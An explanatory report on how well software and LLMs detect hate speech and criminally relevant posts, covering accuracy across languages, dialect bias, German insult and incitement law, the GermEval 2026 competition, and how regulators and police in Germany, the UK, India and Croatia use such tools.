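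In most of the twelve language and country samples in *HateDay*, hate speech against political groups and women was overrepresented among the hateful tweets that the best model failed to rank in the top 1%. Attacks over religion and race were underrepresented. Annotators had also disagreed more often about these missed tweets than about hateful tweets in general.

A likely reason is that researchers have collected more examples of some kinds of hate speech than of others. The models did better where the groups attacked in existing datasets more closely matched those attacked on Twitter, with a correlation of 0.76 across the twelve samples. Performance did not correlate significantly with the amount of labelled data. Twelve samples are not many, but the result suggests that an operator who wants to find attacks on women should collect examples of those attacks rather than more hate speech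 in general.

### What it would cost to read more posts

Because the classifiers ranked tweets fairly well, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software only decides which tweets people read first. They multiplied each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of its early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes), so that hateful tweets with a growing audience ranked highest. They assumed that three moderators would read each selected tweet, at 100 tweets an hour per person, recognise all the hate speech among these tweets and remove it before more people saw it.

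The team took the number of moderators from a filing by X (formerly Twitter) for August to October 2023 and assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech. That workforce would have prevented an average of 24.5% of the engagement with hateful tweets in the six languages for which X gave figures. Moderation would have worked reasonably well in English, French and German, but its effect would have been close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

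Preventing 80% of the engagement in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderator positions and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue. German would cost about $21 million a year, less than half of the €50 million maximum fine under the German law then in force. Using one reader per tweet instead of three would cut the costs by two thirds. The estimates cover only wages, not management, training or technology.

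Preventing engagement with hateful tweets is relatively cheap because the engagement is so concentrated. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares after ten minutes, while the most popular 11% accounted for 80% of all engagement. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets, regardless of popularity, would cost 16.6% of revenue across the eight languages. In German, where there are fewer tweets to read, it would cost about $13.6 million a year. An authority looking for crimes would need something closer to this broader search, because a post can be illegal even if nobody liked it.

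### Gaps between languages

The next table shows the best average precision for each language in the 2026 audit. The last column gives the number of hateful tweets each result is based on. In some languages, that number is so small that the result is uncertain.

| Language | Share of tweets that are hateful | Best average precision | Hateful tweets in the random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 31% | 181 |
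| Spanish | 0.32% | 28% | 97 |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 21% | 32 |
| German | 0.25% | 12% | 74 |
| English | 0.19% | 11% | 58 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 8% | 76 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 8% | 37 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 2% | 151 |

The software does much worse in English than in French, even though most research is on English. The base rate explains a good part of the gap, since a random order would score 0.60% in French but only 0.19% in English. Compared with a random order, the software did about equally well in both languages, scoring 50 to 60 times higher.

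In Turkish, Perspective did only four times better. Ambiguous tweets probably don't explain this, because annotators agreed more in Turkish than in any of the other seven languages. Perspective was still the best tool available, even though it doesn't officially support Turkish.

Operators have even fewer tools to choose from in other languages. Perspective does not support Urdu either, according to *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026). LLMs can process languages for which nobody has trained a classifier, but they don't work equally well in every language. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), LLMs missed on average about 37 of 46 hateful Bengali posts, often because they defaulted to the safe answer "no". In *Explain the Flag* (2026), a detector built on Anthropic's model Claude did worse in Greek than in English or French, and its main problem in Greek was false positives. An operator therefore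 can't assume that a model will err in the same direction in every language.

Accuracy can also differ between countries that share a language. On Nigerian tweets in *HateDay*, a classifier trained for Nigeria had an average precision of 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. However, the annotators' definition of hate speech partly matched that of the classifier's developers. Under the narrower definition in the 2026 audit, Perspective scored highest, at 5%. Software trained for a country may therefore seem better partly because its developers and the annotators define hate speech similarly.

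### Whose posts the software gets wrong

The best-known bias concerns African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the early research. A 2019 study of widely used datasets found that annotators tended to label tweets with features of the dialect as toxic. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call these tweets offensive as other tweets. Also in 2019, Davidson and two colleagues trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the bias in all of them.

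Later work traced part of the problem to the annotators. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. A classifier trained on their labels would flag Black users too often and miss more of the abuse aimed at them.

A difference in false positive rates has a large effect when nearly all posts are harmless. Suppose a tenth of the harmless posts are in the dialect, and the software wrongly flags 2% of these and 1% of the rest. Speakers of the dialect would then receive about 18% of all wrong flags.

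Old classifiers with this bias are still available. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average score for "identity hate" was 8.8 times as high. These are ratios of averages, so they don't show how many posts would score above a given threshold. If nearly all the scores are very low, even a large ratio may make little difference to which posts are flagged.

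For LLMs, the closest recent test concerns reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four moderation systems on 300 posts. Each post contained one of three slurs, against women, gay men or Black people, and had been judged by at least five members of the relevant community. The systems' agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on a kappa scale, where 0 means chance agreement. Agreement was worst for the slur against Black people, for which almost every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right more often than nearly all of the systems.

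Some of this test was unfair to the software. The researchers told the annotators to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a system that sees only the text can't know. WildGuard, which flagged every reclaimed use, was designed for conversations with chatbots. All of the models are also now old. Still, the test suggests that rewording the rule may not fix the problem. When the researchers changed the instructions for Google's ShieldGemma to allow reclaimed language, its scores fell by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. It flagged fewer innocent posts mostly because it now scored both kinds of use lower.

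In Wang and Song's 2026 test, two models missed more attacks on women, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. Hy4 also missed attacks on immigrants slightly more often, by 2.9 points. It classified "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate political comment. Differences between groups in wrongful flagging mostly disappeared when the researchers compared identical sentences. The remaining differences came from reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups.

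Other LLMs have erred in the opposite direction on immigration. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that LLMs labelling TikTok comments flagged too many of those about border control. Classifiers trained on those labels did the same. Comments about border control were four to five times as common among their false positives as among all the comments, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. Only about 11 test comments were on this topic, so these errors barely affected overall accuracy, but a user who often writes about border policy would notice them.

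### When systems disagree about the same post

Two systems can give the same post very different scores. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective. They built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with set phrases, most of them hateful, and sometimes adding a call to action. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for a moderation service from the French company Mistral.

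These averages don't show directly how often the systems would reach different decisions, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same on two systems' scales. Comparing each system's scores for different groups is more informative. OpenAI's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814, but gave the same sentences about "woke people" 0.417. Mistral's service gave the two sets 0.970 and 0.943. At a threshold of 0.6, Mistral's service would classify a sentence with the average score for either group as hateful, but OpenAI's would do so only for the one about Christians.

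Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech, and their list included groups that many rules don't protect, such as opponents of vaccination. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as hate speech rather than the sentences themselves. The systems agreed more closely on sexual orientation, gender and race than on education, class or interest groups. An operator who supplies a written rule should see less disagreement, but one who uses a ready-made service adopts whatever standard its developer chose.

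Even a single model can classify otherwise identical sentences differently depending on the group they name. In Wang and Song's test, swapping only the group's name changed Hy4's classification for at least one group in 10.5% of the hateful sentence templates, compared with 6.2% for DeepSeek and 0.9% for MiniMax.

Flagging a post only when several models agree would remove only some of the errors, because models tend to fail on the same posts. All four of Wang and Song's models were wrong about the same sentence 9.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. These shared errors were concentrated on abuse of individuals, which the models labelled as hate speech and HateCheck did not. Models can therefore agree simply because they all use the same wrong definition.

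### Meta's figures on its own mistakes

Platforms have better data than outside researchers, including user histories and reports from other users, but they rarely publish error rates. Meta published an estimate after announcing in January 2025 that it would use less automated scanning. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as writing that scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes". According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes.

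This would put precision at 80% to 90%, far above anything in the Twitter studies. But the estimate is almost no help in judging how often Meta is wrong about hate speech, because it covers everything Meta removed, and hate speech is a tiny part of that. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 366 million pieces of spam and took down 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct. If all 3.4 million of those removals had been wrong, the overall error rate would have risen by only about one percentage point.

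Meta also reported that it had halved its mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. A company can do this by removing less. Worldwide, removals for hateful conduct fell by 54% between the first quarter of 2024 and the same quarter of 2025. If wrong removals fell by the same proportion, the software would be making about half as many mistakes without having become more accurate.

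Later that year, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) stated that the company had removed less than 1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram, and less than 0.1% wrongly. The second figure looks small because it is a share of everything people posted, nearly all of which was never at risk of removal. If the true shares were just under 1% and 0.1%, about one removal in ten would be wrong. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so 0.1% would mean hundreds of millions of mistaken removals. Neither figure measures how much hate speech Meta missed. Leaked documents cited by Tonneau and colleagues suggest that in 2021 Facebook removed only about 5% of the hate speech on its platform.

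## Can software tell criminal speech from lawful speech?

Software cannot yet reliably tell criminal speech from lawful speech. In a 2026 test on German insult law, the best of four prompted open models found 74% of the criminally relevant tweets, but more than half of the tweets it flagged were not criminally relevant. This task is harder than detecting hate speech because it depends on the author's intent, the audience and whether the post contributes to public debate, and the wording often reveals little about these. Lawyers also disagree about whether the same posts are criminal, so the correct answer is not always clear.

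### Similar posts, different legal outcomes

Six prosecutors from a German internet crime office labelled 351 comments for *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025). One comment in the dataset, "Foreigners/Turks/Muslims out!", counts as lawful, because a call for deportation on its own is generally protected as free expression. Another, which demands that all Muslims be shot, counts as incitement. A good hate speech classifier should flag both, so a flag alone doesn't show that a comment is criminal.

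Sometimes the text alone is not enough to tell whether a comment is criminal. "Rotfront verrecke" (roughly, "death to the Red Front") is a Nazi-era slogan against German communists. Kums and colleagues classed a comment containing it as lawful, but noted that nobody could give a definitive legal judgment without looking at the commenter's profile and earlier posts. They class "Heil Hitler", by contrast, as an offence in every case.

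Many of the comments were chosen because older datasets labelled them as probably illegal. Students without legal training had assigned those older labels, and the new labels differed significantly from them.

Insults are especially difficult. German prosecutors use the insult offences against hateful posts about individuals, although an insult doesn't have to mention a group characteristic to be a crime. There are three main offences:

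- Section 185 of the criminal code covers insult, usually an expression of contempt that nobody could prove true or false.
- Section 186 covers telling others a disparaging "fact" about someone when its truth can't be established.
- Section 187 covers knowingly spreading a false one and carries the highest penalty.

A court also has to weigh the victim's honour against the author's freedom of expression. *Federal Constitutional Court on the difference between expression of an opinion* (Henrich, 2019) summarises a decision on where protection for free expression ends. Abusive criticism is unprotected, and the deciding factor is whether the remark has a factual basis. If it does, the court must balance the two rights.

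Whether an insulting remark is a crime can depend on its background. In a case described by the Federal Constitutional Court, a man whose organisation was in a dispute with a public agency over expenses called a head of department there malicious and antisocial. A criminal court convicted him of insult because it thought the words served only to discredit the official. A court that gave more weight to the dispute could have treated the same words as harsh criticism of how the official did the job. Software that processes only the insulting sentence can't take the dispute into account.

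### Six decisions for judging an insult

Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch (2019), in *From legal to technical concept*, turned the insult offences into six yes-or-no decisions that a person can make from a post's text:

1. Does the post target a living individual or a specific group that stands out from the general public? Governments and companies can count as well. If there is no such target, the post is not punishable.
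2. Is it disparaging, meaning that it expresses contempt or alleges failings that could lower the target's social standing? If not, it is not punishable.
3. Is it a value judgment rather than a factual claim? If it is a factual claim, the assessment stops, because a court would need evidence about whether the claim is true.
4. Is it an abusive insult, a taboo-breaking expression meant only to defame? If so, it is punishable.
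5. Does it contribute to a topic of public interest? If so, it is usually not punishable.
6. Is it abusive criticism, which goes beyond plausible criticism mainly in order to offend? If so, it is usually punishable.

The post about the surprisingly honest Romanian neighbour would probably fail at the second decision, because it praises the only person it mentions. "My Romanian neighbour is a filthy parasite" passes the first three and would probably be punishable under the fourth or sixth. "The mayor is a clown who can't even get the school heating fixed" is also disparaging, but it would usually be protected under the fifth decision.

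"My Romanian neighbour stole my bicycle" stops at the third decision. If the author made the theft up, this could be the most serious of the three offences, but the text alone can't show that. When a dataset requires a yes or no for every post, such a claim is labelled "no". A classifier trained on these labels therefore learns mostly about insult under section 185 and very little about sections 186 and 187, even if its developers name all three.

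The scheme also leaves some cases open. If a grossly abusive post concerns a matter of public interest, a judge has to weigh the circumstances freely. Zufall and colleagues did not try to turn this last step into a rule.

Research has found that laypeople with suitable instructions were reliable enough compared with an expert, though more lenient about what counts as disparaging. It has also found that most offensive posts are not crimes and still contribute to public debate.

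### The 2026 GermEval competition

GermEval is a competition for software that analyses German text. According to KONVENS's *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials* (2026), the four tasks in the 2026 edition were to find calls to action, attacks on the democratic order, statements approving of violence, and defamatory offences under sections 185 to 187. The last task used the six decisions.

ZITiS, the IT office of Germany's security agencies, and researchers from LMU Munich took part in the GermEval 2026 shared task as a team. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) describes their tests on the 3,263 labelled tweets, of which 415 (about 13%) were criminally relevant. They prompted four open models in 28 ways, varying the amount of legal information and including either no labelled tweets or eight as examples.

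The table shows the best version of each model and a smaller Gemma model that the team fine-tuned (trained further) on the labelled tweets. The last row is a simple program that copies the label of the most similar labelled tweet, judged by shared words. The final column shows each result recalculated for a stream in which 1% of posts are criminally relevant, assuming that recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

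| System | Precision | Recall | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B, prompted | 44.5% | 74.0% | 5% |
| Gemma-4 E4B, prompted | 34.1% | 62.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, prompted | 33.8% | 42.6% | 3% |
| EuroLLM 22B, prompted | 18.0% | 74.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-4 E4B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 43.1% | 14% |
| Copying the most similar tweet | 39.1% | 35.9% | 4% |

The prompted models missed 26% to 57% of the criminally relevant tweets. Gemma-4 26B wrongly flagged about 13% of the other tweets. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts were criminally relevant, it would find 740 of them and wrongly flag about 13,300 others. The fine-tuned model would wrongly flag only about 2,600 posts, but it would find just 431 of the 1,000. Gnadt and colleagues conclude that the prompted models could help people decide what to read first but should not make decisions alone.

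The real precision could be higher or lower than in the last column. Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht (2026) explain in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* that the tweets come from a right-wing extremist network, where harsh language is common. The software might wrongly flag fewer posts in an ordinary stream. But copying the label of the most similar tweet worked surprisingly well, which suggests that the tweets use much the same vocabulary. A model that relies on this vocabulary could miss insults elsewhere.

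The competition ranked entries by macro-F1. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for criminally relevant tweets and the F1 for all other tweets:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Gemma-4 26B had an F1 of 0.56 for criminally relevant tweets and 0.91 for the others, so its macro-F1 was 0.73. The 0.91 is high largely because most tweets are not criminally relevant. Even a program that never flagged anything would have a macro-F1 of 0.47.

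GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scored below that, at 0.44, when the prompt contained only the section numbers and titles. It probably flagged far too many tweets. When the researchers asked about the six decisions separately and supplied similar labelled tweets for each, the score rose to 0.716. They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which helped more. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and allowed only "True" or "False" answers, so the test may understate what current models can do.

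The winning entry, by Steigerwald and colleagues, combined nine fine-tuned models that voted on each tweet. Different models tend to make different mistakes, so the majority should be right more often than any one model. The team also added 555 machine-written examples of criminally relevant tweets to the training data. The system came first in all four tasks and scored 0.83 on defamatory offences, compared with 0.74 for the fine-tuned Gemma model on the same hidden test set.

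If the winner's precision and recall were equal, its score of 0.83 would mean both were about 70%. It would then find far more of the criminally relevant tweets than the fine-tuned Gemma model, at similar precision. But if only 1% of tweets were criminally relevant, its precision would still fall to about 14%. The hidden test set had 577 tweets, of which probably only about 73 were criminally relevant, so the winner's true recall could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

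### What the GermEval labels measure

The competition measured how well software reproduces the labels from the six decisions, not whether a prosecutor would bring a charge. One tweet labelled as criminally relevant mocks someone's grammar and calls them a dim-witted cave child, which many prosecutors might not pursue.

A negative label doesn't mean a tweet is lawful. The tweet "In summer, journalists like that get hanged", followed by a winking face, is labelled negative because the task covers only the insult offences. Prosecutors might still examine it under another section of the law.

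One of the ZITiS researchers applied the decisions in turn to 797 of the tweets and found only ten abusive insults as the fourth decision defines them. If the sample was typical, it contained about 100 criminally relevant tweets. Most of these would have depended on the fifth and sixth decisions, which leave the most room for interpretation.

Gemma-4 26B also had trouble with the first decision. Without examples in the prompt, it returned a request for more information instead of a usable answer 648 times. This was often reasonable, since a tweet that attacks "them" or "you lot" doesn't show who is meant. With examples, the model nearly always answered, although the examples added no information about the tweet's target.

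German authorities usually prosecute insult only if the victim files a complaint, as Gnadt and colleagues point out. Detecting an insult before the victim does may therefore not lead to a case. Incitement under section 130 can be prosecuted without a complaint, so automatic detection is more useful there.

### How far people agree about incitement

In their later study of incitement, Zufall and colleagues compared three ways of judging the 156 invented posts. Prosecutors used their legal training and agreed closely with one another. Laypeople who had only the text of section 130 agreed very little. A second group of laypeople answered a series of simpler questions, from which the researchers worked out whether each post was punishable. This group was more consistent than the first and came closer to the prosecutors.

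Agreement was much weaker on the full dataset of about 1,000 posts, most real. On whether a post was punishable, the two lay annotators had a kappa of 0.33 with each other, and 0.43 and 0.37 with a lawyer who checked 101 posts. They agreed better on whether a post attacked a relevant group and whether it incited hatred or violence against anyone. "Inciting hatred" was the hardest question, and one lay annotator agreed with the lawyer on it no more often than expected by chance.

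Legal training does not guarantee agreement on what is criminal. For *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with training in criminal law, criminology or European law to each judge the same 100 English tweets under Greek, Italian and UK law. An earlier project had labelled all the tweets hateful. Each person spent about ten hours on the task, including three studying the laws.

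| Law | All three said prosecutable | Opinions divided | None said prosecutable | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 4 | 48 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Italy | 9 | 33 | 58 | 0.42 |
| UK | 8 | 33 | 59 | 0.43 |

The disagreements were mostly about whether a tweet could incite violence. Two of the three thought "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall" did not necessarily have a racial motive. The third considered it prosecutable, given the political climate and the planned wall on the US–Mexico border. The three were not practising prosecutors and had to work with the laws of three countries, so specialists in one country's law might agree more often.

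Korre and colleagues then asked two LLMs, Qwen2 and Llama 3, to place each tweet on a four-step scale based on how many of the three had called it prosecutable. A program that always answered "not prosecutable" would have been off by an average of 0.76 steps for Greece and Italy and 0.68 for the UK. Llama 3 did worse than this in every version of the test, while Qwen2 did better in some, mostly when the prompt contained labelled examples. Both models are now old, and 100 tweets is a very small sample.

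### Do explicit legal rules help?

Breaking a legal question into smaller ones helps laypeople, but the results for software are mixed. The simplest approach, putting the law into the prompt, is unreliable. It reduced the average error in only 16 of 30 comparisons in tests by Korre and colleagues.

In *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall (2025) tested models on 150 posts from the incitement dataset, using prompts that ranged from the title of the section 130 offence to a full list of its requirements. According to Gnadt and colleagues, the models did better with the more abstract prompts, but they remained well behind legal experts and barely matched laypeople who followed the annotation scheme.

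ZITiS found the opposite for the insult offences. The four open models averaged a macro-F1 of 0.53 when given only the titles and 0.59 when they made the six decisions separately. But the best model did better when one prompt contained all six decisions. The choice of model mattered far more than the amount of legal detail. The two studies covered different offences and used different models, so both results could be correct.

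Rulemapping goes further by taking the final decision away from the LLM. A legal expert draws the offence as a tree of conditions, the LLM answers "yes" or "no" to each condition, and an ordinary program combines the answers. For the first part of section 130(1), the rule looks like this:

offence = (incites hatred OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures) AND targets a protected group or its members AND is suited to disturbing the public peace

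von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, applies this rule to a post demanding that the "subhuman race of German potatoes" be wiped out. "Potato" is a mocking word for ethnic Germans. The post calls for violence, and Germans are a protected group, but in von Cossel's view the last condition fails because a majority population faces no realistic threat of exclusion. The whole rule then gives "no". The decisive condition is one that the post's wording says nothing about, so the LLM needs legal commentary and knowledge of German society to judge it.

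The study compared Rulemapping with two ordinary prompts. One asked only whether a post was punishable under section 130(1). The other contained the same legal material and steps as the tree, but left the model to combine its own answers. On 868 posts, three of the six models reached a precision of 80% to 86% with Rulemapping and found 82% to 89% of the punishable posts. With the ordinary prompts, precision was 28% to 49% for all six models, though most found over 90% of the punishable posts. The detailed prompt was not consistently more precise than the short one, so the gain in precision in this test came from enforcing the rule rather than from explaining it to the model.

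Rulemapping didn't work with every model. GPT-5 mini found only 14% of the punishable posts, and OpenAI's open model OSS 120B found half. Any rule that requires several conditions risks missing punishable posts, because one wrong "no" is enough to reject a post. If a model judges each of three conditions correctly for 95% of punishable posts, and its errors are independent, it will find only 86% of them.

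The main test was also easier than real work, because von Cossel left out the 132 posts on which the two laypeople disagreed. The reference labels were derived from the laypeople's answers to separate questions, which may favour a method that works the same way. The labels also followed the EU's minimum rules, which protect fewer groups than section 130 and, in the version the annotators used, contain no public-peace condition. Some of the method's apparent errors may therefore be correct under German law, and some of its apparently correct answers may be wrong. Von Cossel works for the Rulemapping Group, which sells the method.

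A smaller test used 102 posts labelled by a lawyer. With Rulemapping, GPT-4o found eight of the nine punishable posts and wrongly flagged five others. With the detailed prompt, it found all nine but wrongly flagged 22. The difference is in the same direction as in the main test, but nine punishable posts are too few to measure recall reliably. If 1% of posts were punishable, these figures would give GPT-4o with Rulemapping a precision of about 14%. The best result from the main test, by Mistral Large, would give roughly 40%.

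Some of the false positives from the ordinary prompts would be useful to an authority. The models often flagged Holocaust denial, which counted as a mistake because the test covered only section 130(1). Denial is an offence under another subsection, so a reporting centre would want to see those posts unless they only mentioned the subject.

The tree for section 130(1) took a legal researcher seven to eight hours to build and refine. When a court clarifies one condition, an expert can change the material for that condition without touching the rest. Staff can also see which condition a model marked as met and check that answer first. Von Cossel suggests using a short prompt to search a large stream of posts and Rulemapping to examine the results, before a legal expert reads the posts that remain.

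## Who scans for hate speech, and who must report it?

Media regulators, police forces and researchers all scan for hate speech, but EU law imposes no general duty to search for it. Companies in the EU must tell the authorities about suspected crimes that endanger someone's life or safety, which excludes much criminal hate speech. Nearly all the reports that reach Germany's ZMI therefore come from reporting centres and media regulators rather than from the platforms where the posts appeared.

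### KIVI, the German media regulators' tool

Germany's 14 media authorities, the public bodies that supervise private broadcasting and online media, all use an AI search tool called KIVI. The authority in North Rhine-Westphalia commissioned a feasibility study in 2019. Condat, a Berlin software company, began building the tool in 2020 and had a prototype within six months. KIVI gradually expanded to platforms including Twitter, YouTube, Telegram and the Russian network VK. It now scans more than 10,000 public social media profiles and websites a day, according to the Media Authority of North Rhine-Westphalia's *How We Use Artificial Intelligence to Combat Hate Speech*.

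That figure overstates how much scanning is for hate speech, because KIVI also looks for pornography, depictions of violence and other material harmful to minors. It is also small compared with the 375 million public tweets posted on a single day in 2022, although one profile can contain many posts. KIVI's findings therefore depend heavily on which profiles it scans.

A member of staff reads every post suspected of a violation. KIVI first shows the content's probable category, and staff can have disturbing material blurred before they open it. If they confirm the suspicion, the case goes to the authority's lawyers before the authority takes any step against the author. If not, they return the case to KIVI as a mistake that the tool can learn from.

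This feedback corrects only false positives, because staff don't see the posts that KIVI misses unless somebody complains about them. If staff don't also read a sample of unflagged posts, KIVI could gradually become more precise while still missing the same kinds of hate speech.

The regulators share one tool, KIVI, partly because many channels do not clearly fall under any one regulator. KIVI finds foreign channels that address people in German, and it can pick up violations that concern another German state or another European country. Without a shared tool, a regulator in one state might spend time on an anonymous channel that a colleague elsewhere was already handling.

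### What Bavaria passed on in 2025

The BLM, Bavaria's media authority, reports that in 2025, after review, it sent 51 cases of suspected criminal hate posts to a specialised prosecutors' office in Munich and another 60 to the ZMI. Most of the BLM's criminally relevant cases that year, which also include other kinds of content, came from monitoring with KIVI, and the rest came from complaints and tips.

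Where the BLM sends a case depends on who is responsible for the account or website. For example, KIVI might find the post calling on readers to burn down the house where Romanian families live. If the author runs the account under a real name from Nuremberg, the BLM sends the case to the Munich prosecutors through a shared online folder. If the account is anonymous, or its owner has no connection with Bavaria, the case goes to the ZMI. More than half of the 111 cases went to the ZMI because the BLM could not trace the post to someone in Bavaria.

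The BLM itself could also act against the post's author, since the same post may break Germany's rules on protecting minors in the media. When it suspects both a crime and a breach of those rules, it goes to the prosecutors first, because a criminal investigation takes priority over a fine.

Most of the BLM's work doesn't involve prosecutors. In 2025 it used reporting procedures 1,967 times, opened 164 supervisory proceedings against the people or companies behind the content, and handed 63 cases to prosecutors. These totals include pornography and other violations, so they can't be compared directly with the 111 hate cases. The counts also begin only after staff have reviewed the content KIVI flagged, so they don't show how many flags were wrong.

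In the other direction, the ZMI sent the BLM 1,132 suggestions for deletion in 2025, about nineteen for every hate case it received from the BLM. BLM staff record them in KIVI, which makes it easier to tell the ZMI what happened to them. Regulators, police, prosecutors and independent reporting centres all handle similar posts, so several of them may deal with the same one. In April 2025 the BLM brought these organisations together to coordinate their procedures.

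### The police hub in the United Kingdom

The UK's National Online Hate Crime Hub, run by the National Police Chiefs' Council, uses detection software mainly to follow how hate speech spreads. The software is a dashboard that finds online hate speech in real time. HateLab, a research centre at Cardiff University, developed it in 2017 and tested it with the hub, the Welsh Government and Galop, a charity that supports LGBT+ victims of violence. The hub writes intelligence reports for police, senior civil servants and members of parliament, according to UKRI's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to tackle online hate*. In 2023 the two academics behind HateLab founded the company Nisien.ai to develop the technology further.

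An intelligence report might show police that abuse of Muslims has risen sharply since an attack, without naming anyone who wrote the abuse. False positives can still make the trend misleading.

On an ordinary day with a million posts, of which 2,900 are hateful, the assumed classifier from the earlier base-rate example produces about 12,300 flags. If the number of hateful posts doubles, the total rises to about 14,600, an increase of only 19%. If instead the amount of hate speech stays the same, but so many people quote and condemn a hateful remark that the false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, the total is about 14,300, which looks almost the same on a chart. Somebody has to read a sample of the flagged posts to tell the two situations apart.

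The hub says the dashboard has transformed how its staff track online hate around events of national importance. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Using AI to tackle online hate crime* credits the dashboard with faster responses and better support for victims, but gives no measurements. UKRI, a public research funder, paid for much of the work through one of its councils, so neither account is an independent evaluation.

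The Welsh Government used the software to look for hostility towards Ukrainian refugees in 2022, after someone tore down Ukrainian flags in a village. It found no hate speech, which alone would have been weak evidence because a search can miss coded language, but officials compared the result with other sources that also pointed to general goodwill. The result was useful because they were watching for far-right groups trying to exploit the refugees' arrival.

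Besides showing trends, the dashboard lets users identify people who repeatedly post hate speech and send them replies that challenge it. HateLab gives charities free access for this kind of work. The same software can therefore give a government statistics, help a charity reply to an abusive account, or point police towards a particular person.

### Police scanning in Hyderabad

In Hyderabad, India, the police do the scanning themselves. Their SOCEYE system, launched in May 2026, monitors social media in real time, sends automatic alerts and helps officers get posts removed. It searches for hateful and "communally sensitive" posts, according to the OECD's *Hyderabad Police Deploy AI Tool SOCEYE for Harmful Content Detection*, a machine-written summary in the organisation's database of AI incidents.

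In India, "communal" usually refers to relations between religious communities, so a post could be communally sensitive without attacking anyone. An accurate report that a crowd had damaged a temple might increase tension in the city, and so might a call for calm that repeated a false rumour. Software that finds such posts may do what the police want, even though much of what it finds is not hate speech in any sense used so far.

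The arrangement also omits a step used in Germany, where staff at a media regulator can reject a KIVI case before the police learn of it. With SOCEYE, the police are the first to read an alert. An officer may still decide that the post is harmless, but by then the police have already looked at its author.

According to the OECD database, SOCEYE protects public order because its use has led to the removal of posts. Removals alone don't establish that, because the police would also need to know whether the posts would have caused trouble and how many harmless ones were removed with them.

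### Automatic reports in Croatia

Croatia's new system goes furthest towards automatic reporting. Monitor.hr's *Lansiran AI sustav za automatsku prijavu govora mržnje DORH-u* announced its launch in August 2026. The system scans publicly available content, recognises extremist messages in real time and analyses how they spread. According to the headline, it automatically reports hate speech to DORH, the state attorney's office, which prosecutes crimes.

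"Automatic" could mean that software writes a report for a lawyer to approve, or that it sends the report without anyone reading it. In the earlier example of a million posts, the hypothetical classifier found 200 violent ones and wrongly flagged almost 10,000 others. A lawyer who read 100 posts an hour would need about 100 hours to check all the flagged posts. Without that check, the state attorney would receive roughly 50 wrong reports for every correct one.

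Scanning only accounts that have posted threats before would reduce wrong reports, but the system would miss people who threaten someone for the first time. The operator also needs test results for Croatian, which was not among the eight languages in the Twitter audit.

### Germany's failed reporting duty

Germany tried to make companies supply the reports. A 2021 change to the Network Enforcement Act, its law on illegal posts on social networks, required large platforms to report suspected crimes, including incitement under section 130, to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). Platforms were to send information about the user along with the post so that police could try to identify the author.

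The ZMI opened on 1 February 2022 to receive these reports. Politicians and the BKA expected about 250,000 a year, or nearly 700 a day, leading to perhaps 150,000 new criminal proceedings, according to heise online's *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by "trusted flaggers"* (2025). Civil rights groups feared a mass transfer of personal data to the police.

It did not happen, because Google and Meta challenged the duty in court. In March 2022 the administrative court in Cologne ruled in their favour in interim proceedings. Under the EU's country-of-origin principle, an online service is mainly subject to the law of the member state where it is based, which for both companies was Ireland. The court therefore found that Germany could not impose the reporting duty on them in this way. It did not settle whether a duty to report hate speech would be compatible with free expression or privacy.

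The DSA has since replaced most of the German law. It applies throughout the EU, which avoids the country-of-origin problem, but it requires companies to report a much narrower range of crimes.

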